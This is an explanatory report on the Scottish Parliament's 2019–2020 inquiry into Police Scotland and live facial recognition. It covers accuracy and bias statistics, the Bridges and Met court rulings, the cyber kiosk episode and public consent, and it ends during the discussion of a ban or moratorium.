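# The Scottish Parliament's 2019–2020 inquiry into Police Scotland and live facial recognition

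## Why the Scottish Parliament looked at police facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with stored faces and picks out the most likely match. Between October 2019 and February 2020, the Scottish Parliament's Justice Sub-Committee on Policing examined how police in Scotland used it and whether they should adopt the live form, which checks people as they pass a camera. In its report, *Facial recognition* (11 February 2020), the Sub-Committee found "no justifiable basis" for Police Scotland to invest in the live software then available, because it was known to discriminate against women and people from minority ethnic communities.

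Police Scotland had not used live facial recognition or tested it in public. Members of the Scottish Parliament (MSPs) were examining what the force intended to do, which took some work to establish.

Police Scotland is the national force that replaced eight regional ones in 2013. The Scottish Police Authority (SPA) maintains the force and holds its Chief Constable to account. Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary in Scotland (HMICS; "His" since 2022) inspects both. The Sub-Committee had seven MSPs from five parties, with John Finnie of the Scottish Greens as convener. Its job was to monitor how the 2012 Act that established these arrangements worked in practice.

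### How the technology works

The software searches a still photograph or a frame of video for features that indicate a face, such as eyes, a nose, a mouth and cheekbones. It then measures the face. Examples of these measurements in the Scottish Parliament report are the distance between the eyes, the depth of the eye sockets and the distance from forehead to chin. Newer systems use many more characteristics, including skin colour and texture, and can correct for poor lighting or a turned head. The software stores the result as a list of numbers that represents the face.

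The system then compares that representation with those of known faces and finds the closest. There is always a closest face, even when the person in front of the camera is not in the database, so the system reports a "hit" only when the similarity is above a set threshold. Finally, an officer is supposed to compare the two pictures by eye before approaching anyone.

The threshold is adjustable. Lowering it catches more of the people the police are looking for, but also produces more false alerts, which are hits on people who merely resemble them. Raising it has the opposite effects.

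Live and retrospective facial recognition use this same matching process on different people's faces. In retrospective use, an officer has a picture of a suspect from a past incident, perhaps from CCTV, and the software checks it against a database. Police Scotland was already doing this with the photographs in the UK-wide Police National Database. In live use, the police draw up a watchlist beforehand, and the software compares every face that passes the camera with it. Nearly all of those faces belong to people the police have no interest in. Officers also have to decide quickly how to respond to a live match, before the person walks away.

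The Scottish Police Federation, which represents most of the country's officers, argued to the Sub-Committee that the technology could help find missing children, vulnerable adults and wanted people. It also argued that the technology could compare a suspect's picture with a gallery of known criminals faster than any officer could by hand. The Federation accepted that rules were needed, provided that they were not "burdensome or overly bureaucratic".

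### Two imagined scenes

Police Scotland's ambitions for facial recognition appeared in *Policing 2026*, a ten-year strategy that the force and the Scottish Police Authority wrote together and laid before Parliament on 20 June 2017. They had consulted the public on a draft that spring, received 1,715 survey responses and changed little. Much of the document concerns budgets, staffing and outdated computers. Facial recognition comes up in two short stories about police work in 2026.

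The first follows a constable, Sophie Robertson, through the same shift in 2016 and in 2026. In both years she finds a man bleeding from the head after an assault. In 2016 she has to email a form to the council and then cross the city to collect a disc of CCTV footage. When her shift ends, nobody has identified the attacker, and she expects the enquiry to go on for weeks. In 2026 she opens a council CCTV app on her phone and downloads footage of the assault. Facial recognition software has recognised the suspect. She sends an alert to the whole division, and another team soon arrests him.

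In the second story, set on 3 March 2026, several people steal from shops in the Castle Shopping Centre in Glasgow, and a security guard uploads the CCTV footage through a police website. Artificial intelligence identifies the main suspect by his face, but the pictures of his accomplices are too blurry to identify them. A file on him is filled in automatically, including his known associates, and the AI "begins to build an evidence case". An alert goes out to officers and nearby businesses. CCTV then "picks up" the suspect leaving the centre with an associate, and a community policing team finds them with the stolen goods.

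Neither story specifies which database would be searched, what the threshold for a match would be, or whether an officer would check the match before the alert goes out. Liberty, a human rights organisation, told the Sub-Committee that the references "simply indicate a desire to use the technology to identify suspects". The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, found that the shopping-centre scene didn't explain the expected benefits or the safeguards, and recommended a pause to work them out.

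Both scenes also appear to describe retrospective facial recognition, since Robertson downloads a recording and the guard uploads one. The phrase "live time briefing alert" in her story refers to the message she sends her colleagues. The closest either scene comes to live recognition is when CCTV picks up the shoplifter on his way out, but an operator watching a screen could just as well have spotted him.

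The plan for *live* facial recognition was therefore partly an inference. The Sub-Committee and the press treated it as part of the strategy. Jacques (2019) reported in *MSPs to question police use of facial recognition technology* that the strategy included a proposal to introduce it. But in a joint submission, the campaign groups Open Rights Group and Big Brother Watch pointed out that the strategy left unclear whether the software would work on CCTV stills or on video. They asked for precision because "each distinct use engages people's legal rights in different ways".

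The inference was still reasonable. According to the Scottish Parliament report's summary, Police Scotland said in its submission that it would wait for a pending Bill to create a Scottish Biometrics Commissioner before introducing live facial recognition software. This suggests that the force had some interest in the technology. But it also told MSPs that it had "no current plans" to introduce the software, according to Scottish Legal News' *Holyrood urged to block use of facial recognition technology*. Police Scotland seems to have wanted to keep the option open without having decided how it would use the software.

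### An assessment that found no problem

In March 2018 the SPA and Police Scotland published a summary of their equality and human rights impact assessment of the strategy. Public bodies use these assessments to check whether a policy will treat some groups worse than others or interfere with people's rights. The two bodies predicted no adverse or disproportionate effect on any protected group. They concluded that any impact was "likely to be positive in nature" because continuing engagement with communities would reveal potential inequalities early.

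Liberty called this conclusion "a matter of grave concern". The strategy referred specifically to facial recognition, but the assessment had "identified no potential infringements to any of the rights". Liberty argued that this did not meet section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to have regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. It said that carrying out no analysis of a technology with a known racial and gender bias meant ignoring the problem "wilfully or otherwise".

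The assessors were looking at a ten-year plan for an entire police service, and nobody had chosen any software for them to test. That would have justified writing that the effect of facial recognition was unknown and needed its own assessment later, but it did not justify predicting a positive effect. The prediction also depended on the promised engagement with communities, and by the time of the inquiry MSPs had seen a case in which that engagement had not happened.

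### The cyber kiosks

That case concerned cyber kiosks, formally called "digital device triage systems". These are desktop computers that can bypass the password on a phone or tablet, copy its contents and search the copy. Police Scotland wanted frontline officers to use them to check quickly whether a phone held any evidence, so that the force could return irrelevant phones sooner.

The Scottish Parliament's *Report on Police Scotland's proposal to introduce the use of digital device triage systems*, which the Sub-Committee published in April 2019, describes how Police Scotland tried out kiosks in Edinburgh and Stirling in 2016. Officers examined 195 phones and 262 SIM cards in Edinburgh and 180 devices in Stirling. The force had not assessed the effects on human rights, equality, communities, data protection or security beforehand. The phones belonged to suspects, witnesses and victims,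 and nobody told them they were part of a trial.

The trials also produced little evidence. Police Scotland counted the devices but collected no data on why officers had seized them or whether the searches had helped a prosecution. It told prosecutors that results had been "excellent" in Edinburgh and "mixed" in Stirling, then asked for their support based only on the Edinburgh results. The Sub-Committee pressed for the report on the Stirling trial, and the force eventually replied that no such report existed.

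In April 2018 Police Scotland bought 41 kiosks for £370,684 before tax. It could authorise contracts of up to £500,000 itself. Running costs would have taken the total over that limit, but the Scottish Police Authority (SPA) counted only the purchase price. On 2 May, nearly four weeks after the contract was awarded, the SPA's board approved the plan that included the kiosks.

Kenneth Hogg, the SPA's interim chief officer at the time, defended the lack of a community impact assessment. He told MSPs that officers in local stations would only be doing what specialists in regional hubs already did, so operational policing had not changed. The same argument would extend easily to live facial recognition. Police Scotland already matched faces against stored photographs, and someone could describe matching them on the street as the same activity in a new place. But the argument leaves out scale.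 A tool that moves from a few specialists to hundreds of frontline officers affects many more people, and a camera that checks everyone on a street affects even more.

HMICS reviewed the affair in its *Thematic Inspection of the Scottish Police Authority* (2019). It criticised Police Scotland for giving "insufficient consideration" to human rights, equality and the impact on communities, and the SPA for failing to think through the plan it was approving. HMICS had already recommended in 2014 that the force routinely assess community impact. It judged the Sub-Committee's scrutiny of the kiosks effective, but noted significant delay and damage to the police's reputation. It also recorded that some people complained that the Sub-Committee was duplicating the SPA's work or making up for it, and straying into operational matters.

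Police Scotland had meant to put the kiosks into use in September 2018, but postponed the roll-out month by month until December. In January 2019 the Chief Constable promised not to deploy them until the force had dealt with the questions of legality and consent. The roll-out began on 20 January 2020, about 16 months later than planned. The Scottish Police Authority's *Update on Digital Triage Devices and Lessons Learned* (2020) records that Police Scotland had by then accepted that its trials "fell below the standard" the public could expect. Police Scotland had an independent lawyer's opinion that the kiosks were lawful, but the Scottish Human Rights Commission and the campaign group Privacy International still maintained that the law was too unclear and that Parliament should legislate.

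For nearly two years, the force owned equipment that it could not use, and MSPs were asking basic questions about it after the money had been spent. The Sub-Committee concluded in 2019 that police should assess the benefits and risks of any new technology before introducing it. Facial recognition was in the same ten-year strategy and raised similar questions about privacy and legal powers, but there was no contract yet, so there was still time to apply that rule.

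### The inquiry

The Sub-Committee issued its call for evidence on 4 October 2019. "Facial recognition could be a useful tool for police," Finnie said at the launch, but added that it was invasive and that MSPs had "a number of concerns". They asked about both live and retrospective use, and about images from sources including body-worn cameras at protests and football matches.

The inquiry's remit was to consider whether police use of facial recognition in Scotland was lawful, ethical, necessary, proportionate and transparent. Police use could pass one of these tests and fail another. For instance, a court might find that the police have the legal power to scan a crowd, but critics could still argue that the scan was unnecessary or that the arrests did not justify the intrusion on everyone else. Jacques, writing when the inquiry opened, listed only four tests, omitting "necessary"; the final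 report lists all five.

The Sub-Committee received 27 written submissions from police bodies, regulators, lawyers, academics, campaigners and a few private individuals, and held three hearings. At the first, on 21 November 2019, it questioned three academics: Christopher Lawless, a sociologist at Durham University; Joe Purshouse, a lecturer in criminal law at the University of East Anglia; and Anna Bobak, a psychologist at the University of Stirling (Scottish Parliament, *Justice Sub-Committee on Policing*, 2019).

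The witnesses at the second hearing were a regulator and three critics of the technology. According to the Parliament's record of 5 December 2019, the regulator was Ken Macdonald of the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law across the UK. The critics were Griff Ferris of Big Brother Watch, Matthew Rice of Open Rights Group and Tatora Mukushi of the Scottish Human Rights Commission.

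The police gave evidence last, so they could respond to earlier witnesses. According to the Parliament's record of 16 January 2020, Duncan Sloan, a temporary assistant chief constable, represented Police Scotland, while Lynn Brown, the interim chief executive, and Tom Nelson, the director of forensic services, represented the SPA. The Sub-Committee considered trials of live facial recognition by South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police, but neither force appeared at a hearing or sent a submission, so MSPs had to learn about the trials from others.

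## Evidence on accuracy and bias

At the hearing on 5 December 2019, Griff Ferris of Big Brother Watch told MSPs that the Metropolitan Police's live system had an inaccuracy rate of 98%, and that the rate in South Wales was 91%. He said the technology "misidentifies people at much higher rates than it identifies them". Both percentages are genuine, but the 98% figure does not mean that the software got 98 out of every 100 faces wrong.

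### Where 98% and 91% came from

The figures come from Big Brother Watch's *The Lawless Growth of Facial Recognition in UK policing* (2018), for which the group sent freedom of information requests to police forces. The Scottish Parliament report attributes them to information that the Metropolitan Police published in 2017. That cannot be right for the South Wales data, which run to March 2018.

In London the software had produced 104 alerts, of which 102 were false. The two correct matches did not lead to arrests either. Police were no longer looking for one of the people, and the other was on a watchlist of people known for repeatedly contacting public figures. In South Wales there were 2,685 alerts between 29 May 2017 and 11 March 2018, of which 2,451 were false. Officers stopped 31 people whom the system had wrongly matched and asked them to prove who they were. They arrested 15 people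 after correct matches. (Big Brother Watch gave this as 0.005% of matches, but 15 out of 2,685 is about 0.6%.)

The Met told The Herald that it did not consider its 102 cases "false positive matches", because officers made further checks after an alert. But those checks didn't catch every mistake. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2017, officers told Big Brother Watch that they had stopped around five wrongly matched people in one day.

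Independent evidence was also available by the time of the inquiry. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reported on a University of Essex study that the Met had commissioned. The researchers attended six trials and found that 34 of 42 matches (81%) were wrong.

### What the percentages measure

All of these percentages are shares of *alerts*. They leave out nearly everyone who walked past the camera, because few people set off an alert. BBC's *2,000 wrongly matched with possible criminals at Champions League* reports that 2,297 of the 2,470 alerts at the 2017 final in Cardiff were wrong, or 93%. About 170,000 people were in the city for the match. If each of them had passed a camera once, the system would have wrongly flagged about 1.4% of them. The true share depends on how many people the cameras scanned, and the counts are uncertain. Biometric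 Update later gave 2,554 false alerts for the same event, which is more than Big Brother Watch's total for the whole period to March 2018.

An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows how a small error rate among passers-by can become a large one among alerts. Suppose that 100,000 people pass a camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist:

- The software detects 90% of the 20, which gives 18 true alerts.
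- It wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 99,980, which gives about 100 false alerts.
- Of the 118 alerts, about 100 are false, or roughly 85%.

The software in this example wrongly flags only one in 1,000 people who are not on the watchlist, yet most of its alerts are false because wanted people are rare in a crowd. If 200 of the 100,000 people were on the watchlist, the same software would produce 180 true alerts and still about 100 false ones, so only about 36% of its alerts would be false.

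An officer who receives an alert needs to know what share of alerts are false to judge how far to trust it. A passer-by would care more about the share of passers-by whom the system wrongly flags. A force can also use that second rate to predict how many false alerts a large crowd will produce. Neither rate measures how many wanted people the software misses. To measure that, testers have to put volunteers on a watchlist and send them past the camera, because in ordinary use nobody knows how many wanted people walked by.

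### Arrests and the police case

Ferris also estimated that South Wales Police had scanned 500,000 people and made 30 arrests, or about one arrest for every 17,000 people scanned. This ratio is useful for weighing what the police gained against the number of people they scanned. It is not an error rate, because even a system that never made a mistake would produce few arrests if few wanted people came past. The value of the arrests also depends on how serious the suspected offences were, and Big Brother Watch reported that the South Wales deployments typically targeted petty offenders.

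The police side offered MSPs little evidence of results. The Scottish Police Federation gave examples of what the technology might do, such as finding missing children. The Federation concluded that facial recognition would let Police Scotland work more efficiently and effectively, but the trials in England and Wales had not yet shown this.

Diana Miranda of Northumbria University had interviewed police officers about body-worn cameras and how these might be combined with live facial recognition. According to the Scottish Parliament's account of her submission, some officers were confident that it would be useful, while others doubted that it was accurate or robust enough and did not trust a computer-controlled process. Some also worried that constant filming would go against the spirit of body-worn video and damage relations with the public. Police Scotland's witness, Duncan Sloan, told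 MSPs that the technology had "a long way to go" before the force would use it, "if we ever would".

### The testimony on bias

Anna Bobak, the Stirling psychologist, explained to MSPs how bias gets into the software. Developers train a matching algorithm on a large set of labelled photographs, and it becomes best at distinguishing the kinds of faces most common in that set. If the photographs are mainly of white men, it will be more accurate for white men. The police cannot correct this because they don't control the algorithm. Bobak advised them to be "quite wary" of suppliers' claims.

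The Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group, which advises the UK government, had made the same point about training data in an interim report in February 2019. According to DIGIT, the group also warned that officers using the software might begin to "defer to the algorithm's decision" and skip the checks that are supposed to catch errors. If they did, a biased system would lead directly to biased stops.

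Observers from Big Brother Watch and two other groups saw two false alerts in a few minutes of watching the system at the 2017 Carnival, both of which matched a woman with a man. Big Brother Watch's *Scottish Parliament evidence session on police facial recognition* (2019) records that Ferris told MSPs that plain-clothes police in east London had detained a 14-year-old Black boy in school uniform after a false match. These cases show the harm a mistake can do, but they are far too few to establish whether mistakes fall more often on one group.

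The Law Society of Scotland doubted whether anyone could properly test the software for accuracy and bias. It told the Sub-Committee that suppliers were likely to treat their algorithms as commercial secrets, so outsiders could analyse only the results. Matthew Rice of Open Rights Group said that the police were in essence "relying on another organisation's ethics".

Witnesses proposed several remedies. Bobak wanted a computer scientist to check suppliers' claims before the police bought anything. Christopher Lawless suggested that a Scottish Biometrics Commissioner could verify the claims and set basic standards, and he mentioned calls for police to publish performance data. Tom Nelson of the SPA said the whole system should pass testing before anyone wrote a business case for it.

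The Sub-Committee relied on this testimony and on published work, and commissioned no test of its own. The Met and South Wales Police both used NeoFace Watch, made by the Japanese company NEC, and in 2018 Big Brother Watch complained that nobody had tested it for demographic differences. The Scottish Police Authority's *Discussion Paper on the Potential Adoption of Live Facial Recognition* (2025) cites a 2022 audit by the University of Cambridge, which found that neither force had transparently evaluated its software for bias.

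The MSPs therefore had good reason to suspect bias in the software on offer, but no measurement of it. They overstated their evidence about this product when they wrote that the technology was "known" to discriminate. Their advice not to buy it needed less evidence, because a police force should not buy software that nobody has tested for a well-documented fault.

### Accuracy since the inquiry

More recent figures do not support the claim that live facial recognition is inaccurate. According to South East Londoner, the share of the Met's alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. Biometric Update reported that false alerts in South Wales had dropped to zero by 2022.

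Critics often quote running totals, which hide improvements in accuracy. Big Brother Watch's *New report says Government should “urgently stop live facial recognition”* (2023) reported that 89% of the two forces' matches since they introduced the technology were false, while accepting that accuracy was improving. According to STV News, Liam McArthur, a former member of the Sub-Committee, asked the Scottish Government in 2024 about reports of 2,833 false alerts and 72 arrests in South Wales. Big Brother Watch had earlier counted 2,451 false alerts there by March 2018, so most of the 2,833 came from the force's first year with the technology.

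The Metropolitan Police reported in 2026 that more than three million faces had passed its cameras in the previous year and that 12 alerts had been false, or about one for every 250,000 faces. At that rate, the imaginary crowd of 100,000 people in the example would usually produce no false alerts, rather than 100.

The most detailed recent results are in the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the force ran 24 operations in Croydon, south London, with cameras on lampposts and other street furniture instead of on a van. More than 470,000 people walked past. Officers made 173 arrests, including one of a man wanted for rape, and there was one false alert. That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people, around six times the rate Ferris estimated for South Wales. The Met also reported that crime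 in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same period a year earlier. It did not compare the area with similar places that had no cameras, so the fall is weak evidence that the cameras reduced crime.

The Met chose a favourable place for its pilot, picking Croydon because it was a crime hotspot where earlier deployments had gone well. British Transport Police tried live facial recognition at busy London railway stations. By June 2026, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), the force had scanned over 330,000 faces and received one alert, which was false. The error rate was therefore 100% of alerts, but about one in 330,000 faces scanned. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reported that by September the force had scanned over 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, with one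 false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition.

Nevertheless, the police now have a much stronger case that live facial recognition is useful than they did in 2020, at least in London. Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, over a quarter of them of people involved in violence against women and girls. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner (2025) described a case in which an alert led officers to a dangerous man who was with a six-year-old girl, and wrote of dreading what might otherwise have happened.

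None of these figures include the wanted people the cameras missed, and a high threshold makes such misses more likely. University of Cambridge researchers measured this for Essex Police by recruiting nearly 200 people to walk past the cameras during a real deployment. The system correctly identified only about half of those on the watchlist, according to Vibe 107.6.

False alerts are now rare but can still be serious. The Met says that nobody has ever been arrested because of one, and that the person in Croydon had only a brief conversation with officers. In another London case, which South East Londoner reported, officers held a wrongly matched man for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, even though he had shown them several identity documents.

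### Bias since the inquiry

The first thorough test of the English and Welsh software came in 2023, when the Met and South Wales Police had the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, compare how well it worked for different groups. According to the Scottish Police Authority's summary, the laboratory found settings at which the differences between groups were not statistically significant, meaning that chance could explain them. The result applies only to those settings, so a force that lowered the threshold to catch more people could not rely on it.

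Two tests of Essex Police's software produced different results. According to Essex Police (2026), the National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant bias in correct or false identifications at thresholds of 55, 60 and 65. The Cambridge researchers found that the system was significantly more likely to recognise Black people on the watchlist than people from other ethnic groups, and also more likely to recognise men than women. The ethnic difference is almost the reverse of what witnesses had told MSPs, which was that the technology worked best on white faces. It is still unfair, because a wanted Black person is more likely to be caught than a wanted white person.

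The Cambridge team also found signs of racial bias. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* quotes its finding that four of the six false matches involved Black people, who accounted for 23.8% of the 2,251 observations. If false matches occurred at random, a result at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. But the observations came from fewer than 200 volunteers, so many were repeat sightings of the same faces, and the researchers called the finding "suggestive rather than conclusive". Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reported that Essex Police had paused its use of the technology. By 20 March 2026, the force had updated the software, revised its policies and was preparing to resume, according to Big Brother Watch's *Essex Police to resume deploying facial recognition following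 bias risks* (2026).

The Met's system wrongly flagged ten people on the street between September 2024 and September 2025, and eight of them were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Even if half of everyone scanned had been Black, at least eight of the ten would be Black by chance only about one time in 18. The algorithm may not be the cause. If a watchlist contains many Black people, a Black passer-by has more potential lookalikes on it. Location also matters, and the Greater London Authority reported that over half of the Met's deployments in 2024 were in areas with a higher proportion of Black residents.

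A weaker claim about racial bias therefore still holds. The laboratory found no significant differences between groups at some settings, but it did not clear the software at every setting. Errors are also now so rare that even a large difference between groups is hard to detect. They affect a handful of people a year in London, compared with thousands in South Wales in 2017. There is less evidence on gender, and it comes mainly from the Cambridge finding that the Essex system missed more women than men.

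The secrecy of the algorithms, which concerned the Law Society, has only partly hindered testing. Police still buy the software, and Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the Met's work on live facial recognition, confirmed to a UK Parliament committee that the force's algorithm comes from NEC. But the laboratory and the Cambridge researchers could compare results between groups without seeing the code. Their findings apply to one version of one product, at particular thresholds. Police Scotland could not rely on the Met's results if it bought different software, and it would need new tests whenever the supplier changed the algorithm.

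## Evidence on law, public consent and stored police photographs

The inquiry opened a month after South Wales Police won the UK's first court ruling on live facial recognition. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, had challenged the force with Liberty's support. According to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), he said the cameras had captured his image twice. The first time was in December 2017, when police scanned shoppers on Queen Street from a van for eight hours. The second was at a defence exhibition in March 2018. He was not on a watchlist either time.

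The High Court in Cardiff dismissed his claim on every ground on 4 September 2019. The judges accepted that scanning his face interfered with his right to a private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. But the Convention permits interference that is "in accordance with the law" and proportionate, and they found that this was both. They called the police's common law powers "amply sufficient". These powers come from court decisions rather than an Act of Parliament.

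English and Welsh rulings do not bind Scottish courts. However, the Human Rights Act, the Data Protection Act and the Equality Act all apply in Scotland, so MSPs needed to know how far the ruling applied there.

Witnesses advised MSPs to read the court ruling narrowly. Ken Macdonald of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) said that it concerned a specific case and could not serve as "a general framework". The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, had said in an Opinion published on 31 October 2019 that the ruling was not a "blanket authorisation". She wanted police to meet higher standards than the court had set.

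Joe Purshouse, the criminal law lecturer, also stressed the particular facts of the case. He pointed out that the common law powers were general and older than the technology, and that forces used them inconsistently, with some looking only for serious criminals and others pursuing antisocial behaviour. Christopher Lawless asked what the court would have decided if a false match had harmed the claimant.

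### The appeal

Bridges' appeal was still pending when the Sub-Committee reported. On 11 August 2020, six months later, three judges unanimously overturned much of the ruling. The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020) gives their decision on each of his five grounds:

- Bridges won on the legal basis. The police relied on the Data Protection Act, a code of practice for surveillance cameras and their own policies. None of these made clear where officers could use the system or whom they could put on a watchlist, so officers had too much discretion.
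- He lost on proportionality. The judges weighed the actual and expected benefits, which they thought potentially great, against the effect on Bridges, which they thought minor.
- He won on the data protection impact assessment. The police had written it on the basis that the cameras did not infringe Article 8, which made it deficient.
- He lost on whether the police had the policy document that the Data Protection Act 2018 requires. The judges did not need to decide this, because both deployments took place before the Act came into force.
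- He won on the equality duty. The police had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges noted that there was no clear evidence that it was.

The first of these findings confirmed the Sub-Committee's doubts about the legal framework. The last supported Liberty's complaint about the assessment of *Policing 2026*, which had predicted no adverse effects without examining any software. South Wales Police had lost in court for a similar failure to investigate, although it was already scanning people's faces and Police Scotland was not.

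The Court of Appeal found the police's use of the technology proportionate, whereas the Sub-Committee had seen too little evidence that police could use it proportionately. The court weighed the system's benefits against its effect on one man. That comparison favours the police, because a scan lasting a fraction of a second does little to any one passer-by. In his evidence to MSPs, Griff Ferris of Big Brother Watch had instead compared the arrests with the half a million people scanned.

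### The Metropolitan Police ruling

The Metropolitan Police won the second major case on 21 April 2026. The claimants were Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, and Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom officers had stopped near London Bridge in February 2024. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, Holgate and Farbey (2026) record that the software had matched Thompson with his brother, who was on bail on suspicion of inflicting grievous bodily harm on him. The officers doubted they had the right man but still questioned him and threatened to arrest him.

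Thompson was the kind of claimant Lawless had asked about. But the Met paid him a settlement and he withdrew his claim about the stop itself, so the court never answered Lawless's question. It considered only whether the policy the Met adopted in September 2024 left officers too much discretion.

That policy is much more specific than the one in South Wales. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) lists three permitted uses: at hotspots for crime or missing people, in security operations such as those for major events, and where intelligence suggests that a particular wanted person will be present. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) explains that the Met finds crime hotspots by laying a grid of hexagons over London and scoring each one on three years of crime data. Hexagons in the top quarter for their police command area qualify.

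The claimants argued that parts of the policy could justify using the cameras in more than half of London. According to *AI and Policing*, a post on Panopticon, the legal blog of a barristers' chambers that acted for the Met, the judges replied that a broad power can still be lawful if rules prevent officers from using it arbitrarily. The judges found that the Met's rules did prevent this.

Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight* credits the lawsuit with making the Met tighten its policy, which no longer allows watchlists to include "victims" or "associates" of wanted people. The lawsuit may have been only part of the reason. Holgate and Farbey note that the Met had decided to review the policy ten weeks before the claim began, although by then it had had more than three years to consider the Bridges judgment.

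The claimants did not challenge the policy's proportionality or rely on the equality duty, so the court did not rule on either. Page adds that the court declined to consider permanent cameras like those in Croydon, calling the matter "speculation". Thompson said he intended to appeal.

Together, the two cases suggest that a police force can satisfy the legality test by publishing a detailed policy, without a new Act of Parliament. That weakens one argument for legislating first in Scotland, but it doesn't remove the risk of a lawsuit. HMICS had told MSPs that without a specific legal framework or code, any deployment was "highly likely" to end up in the Scottish courts.

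### The gap in Scots law

The Criminal Procedure (Scotland) Act 1995 covers the fingerprints and DNA that police take from people they arrest, including how long police may keep them, but it does not mention photographs of faces. An independent advisory group that the Scottish Government set up in 2017 found that other parts of the UK had given police explicit authority to take photographs in custody. The group concluded that a legal framework for biometrics was "not only desirable but necessary".

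HMICS recommended in January 2016 that the government consider legislating on photographs, and told the Sub-Committee nearly four years later that this had not happened. When MSPs asked Duncan Sloan of Police Scotland whether updating the 1995 Act would help, he answered "absolutely". The Scottish Government promised only to consider the question as part of a wider review of how long police may keep biometric data.

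This gap in the law on stored photographs also affects live facial recognition, which depends on them. The Court of Appeal explained that South Wales Police built its watchlists mainly from custody photographs. A Scottish force that did the same would rely on images that no Scottish statute specifically allowed it to keep.

### Strict necessity

Separately, the Data Protection Act 2018 treats face measurements that identify someone as sensitive data. To process them, the police must either have the person's consent or show that the processing is "strictly necessary" for law enforcement. Macdonald told MSPs that both conditions were difficult to meet.

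Valid consent must be informed, freely given and clearly signalled. Macdonald called this "a totally impractical condition" in a public place. South Wales Police advertised its deployments on social media, handed out cards and put up large notices about 100 metres from the cameras, but Bridges said he saw no sign before he was within about ten feet of the van. Even people who notice a sign can refuse only by staying away from the street, which is hard for those who work there.

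Macdonald described strict necessity as "a very high bar". The police would have to show why they needed facial recognition on a given occasion and why other methods would not have worked. If officers could find a wanted man by calling at his home, for example, they would find it hard to argue that they needed to scan a crowd for him. Macdonald said that deployments should be brief and narrowly focused, and that a "fishing exercise" would be unacceptable.

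In her Opinion, Denham found it difficult to see how a force could show strict necessity without thoroughly evaluating whether the technology worked. False alerts have fallen sharply since 2020, which makes the test easier to meet, but a force still has to explain why it could not use a less intrusive method. Denham also thought that watchlists of people suspected of minor offences were less likely to pass.

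The Crown Office and Procurator Fiscal Service, which prosecutes crime in Scotland, told MSPs that courts might still admit evidence the police had gathered without lawful authority. Prosecutors and then judges would consider whether the police had acted fairly. Purshouse called fairness a subjective standard, but he did not want the prosecution of a serious crime to fail because of a technical oversight.

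Given the Crown Office's position, the fear of losing evidence would do little to restrain the police. It would restrain them even less in live recognition, where a match often only leads officers to someone they already have grounds to arrest. Most enforcement would have to come from regulators and lawsuits.

### What the public would accept

Policing by consent differs from consent in data protection law. It depends on general public approval, so a force could police by consent even if some of the people it scanned objected. MSPs received little evidence about public approval, partly because Police Scotland had never used live facial recognition on the public.

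The best survey came from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which questioned people online in July 2019 about facial recognition in the public and private sectors. Nearly half thought they should be able to consent or opt out, and nearly a third were uncomfortable with police use. The institute found that people would accept the technology when there was a clear public benefit, but that they supported police use only in specific circumstances and expected safeguards. It also found that most people did not know enough to have an informed opinion.

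That last finding makes the others less reliable, since people who know little about a technology may change their minds when they see it in use. The Scottish Parliament's account of the survey gives neither the sample size nor separate results for Scotland. The survey is reasonable evidence against assuming that the public would approve of every police use of the technology, but it cannot show that Scots would reject a limited one.

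In January 2020, Niall Hamilton-Smith of the University of Stirling and two colleagues published a study of how police used hand-held and body-worn cameras at Scottish football matches. They found that filming had damaged relations between police and fans, and some interviewees called it intimidating and provocative. This evidence comes from real experience in Scotland, but the cameras did not recognise faces. Fans may also have reacted to an officer pointing a camera at them, which would not happen with a fixed camera. The study still supports Purshouse's warning that live facial recognition could increase tension with football fans.

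Ferris, and Matthew Rice of Open Rights Group, argued that the technology would also discourage protest. Rice said that people who feel watched may change what they do, even if nobody is watching them. Police use of the technology at the defence exhibition in Cardiff shows why a protester might worry. People involved in earlier protests there had caused criminal damage and made bomb hoax calls, and one of the 2018 watchlists consisted of people police had arrested at the event the year before. The cameras, which pointed at the entrance, produced one correct match and no arrests.

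Some people would plausibly stay away from a protest in these conditions, but the Sub-Committee heard no measurement of how many. Carlo later told the High Court that she had avoided events because of the cameras, but she campaigns against the technology, so her behaviour is weak evidence of how most people would act. The High Court accepted that facial recognition at protests could affect freedom of expression and assembly, and gave weight to the Met's policy, which requires officers to consider this before each deployment. Sloan had accepted in 2020 that free expression was in tension with the duty to keep people safe.

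The Sub-Committee inferred a lack of public consent from the lawsuits in England and Wales. This inference was weak because a single determined claimant is enough to bring a lawsuit, and Bridges and Carlo were both campaigners.

### A ban, a pause or a code

Ferris thought police should never use live facial recognition. He objected that it scans everybody in view without their consent, which greater accuracy would not change. Liberty was also campaigning for a ban. Angela Daly, a law lecturer at the University of Strathclyde, pointed to San Francisco's ban. She doubted that a code of practice could make mass monitoring acceptable where the public had not agreed to it, and recommended at least a moratorium.

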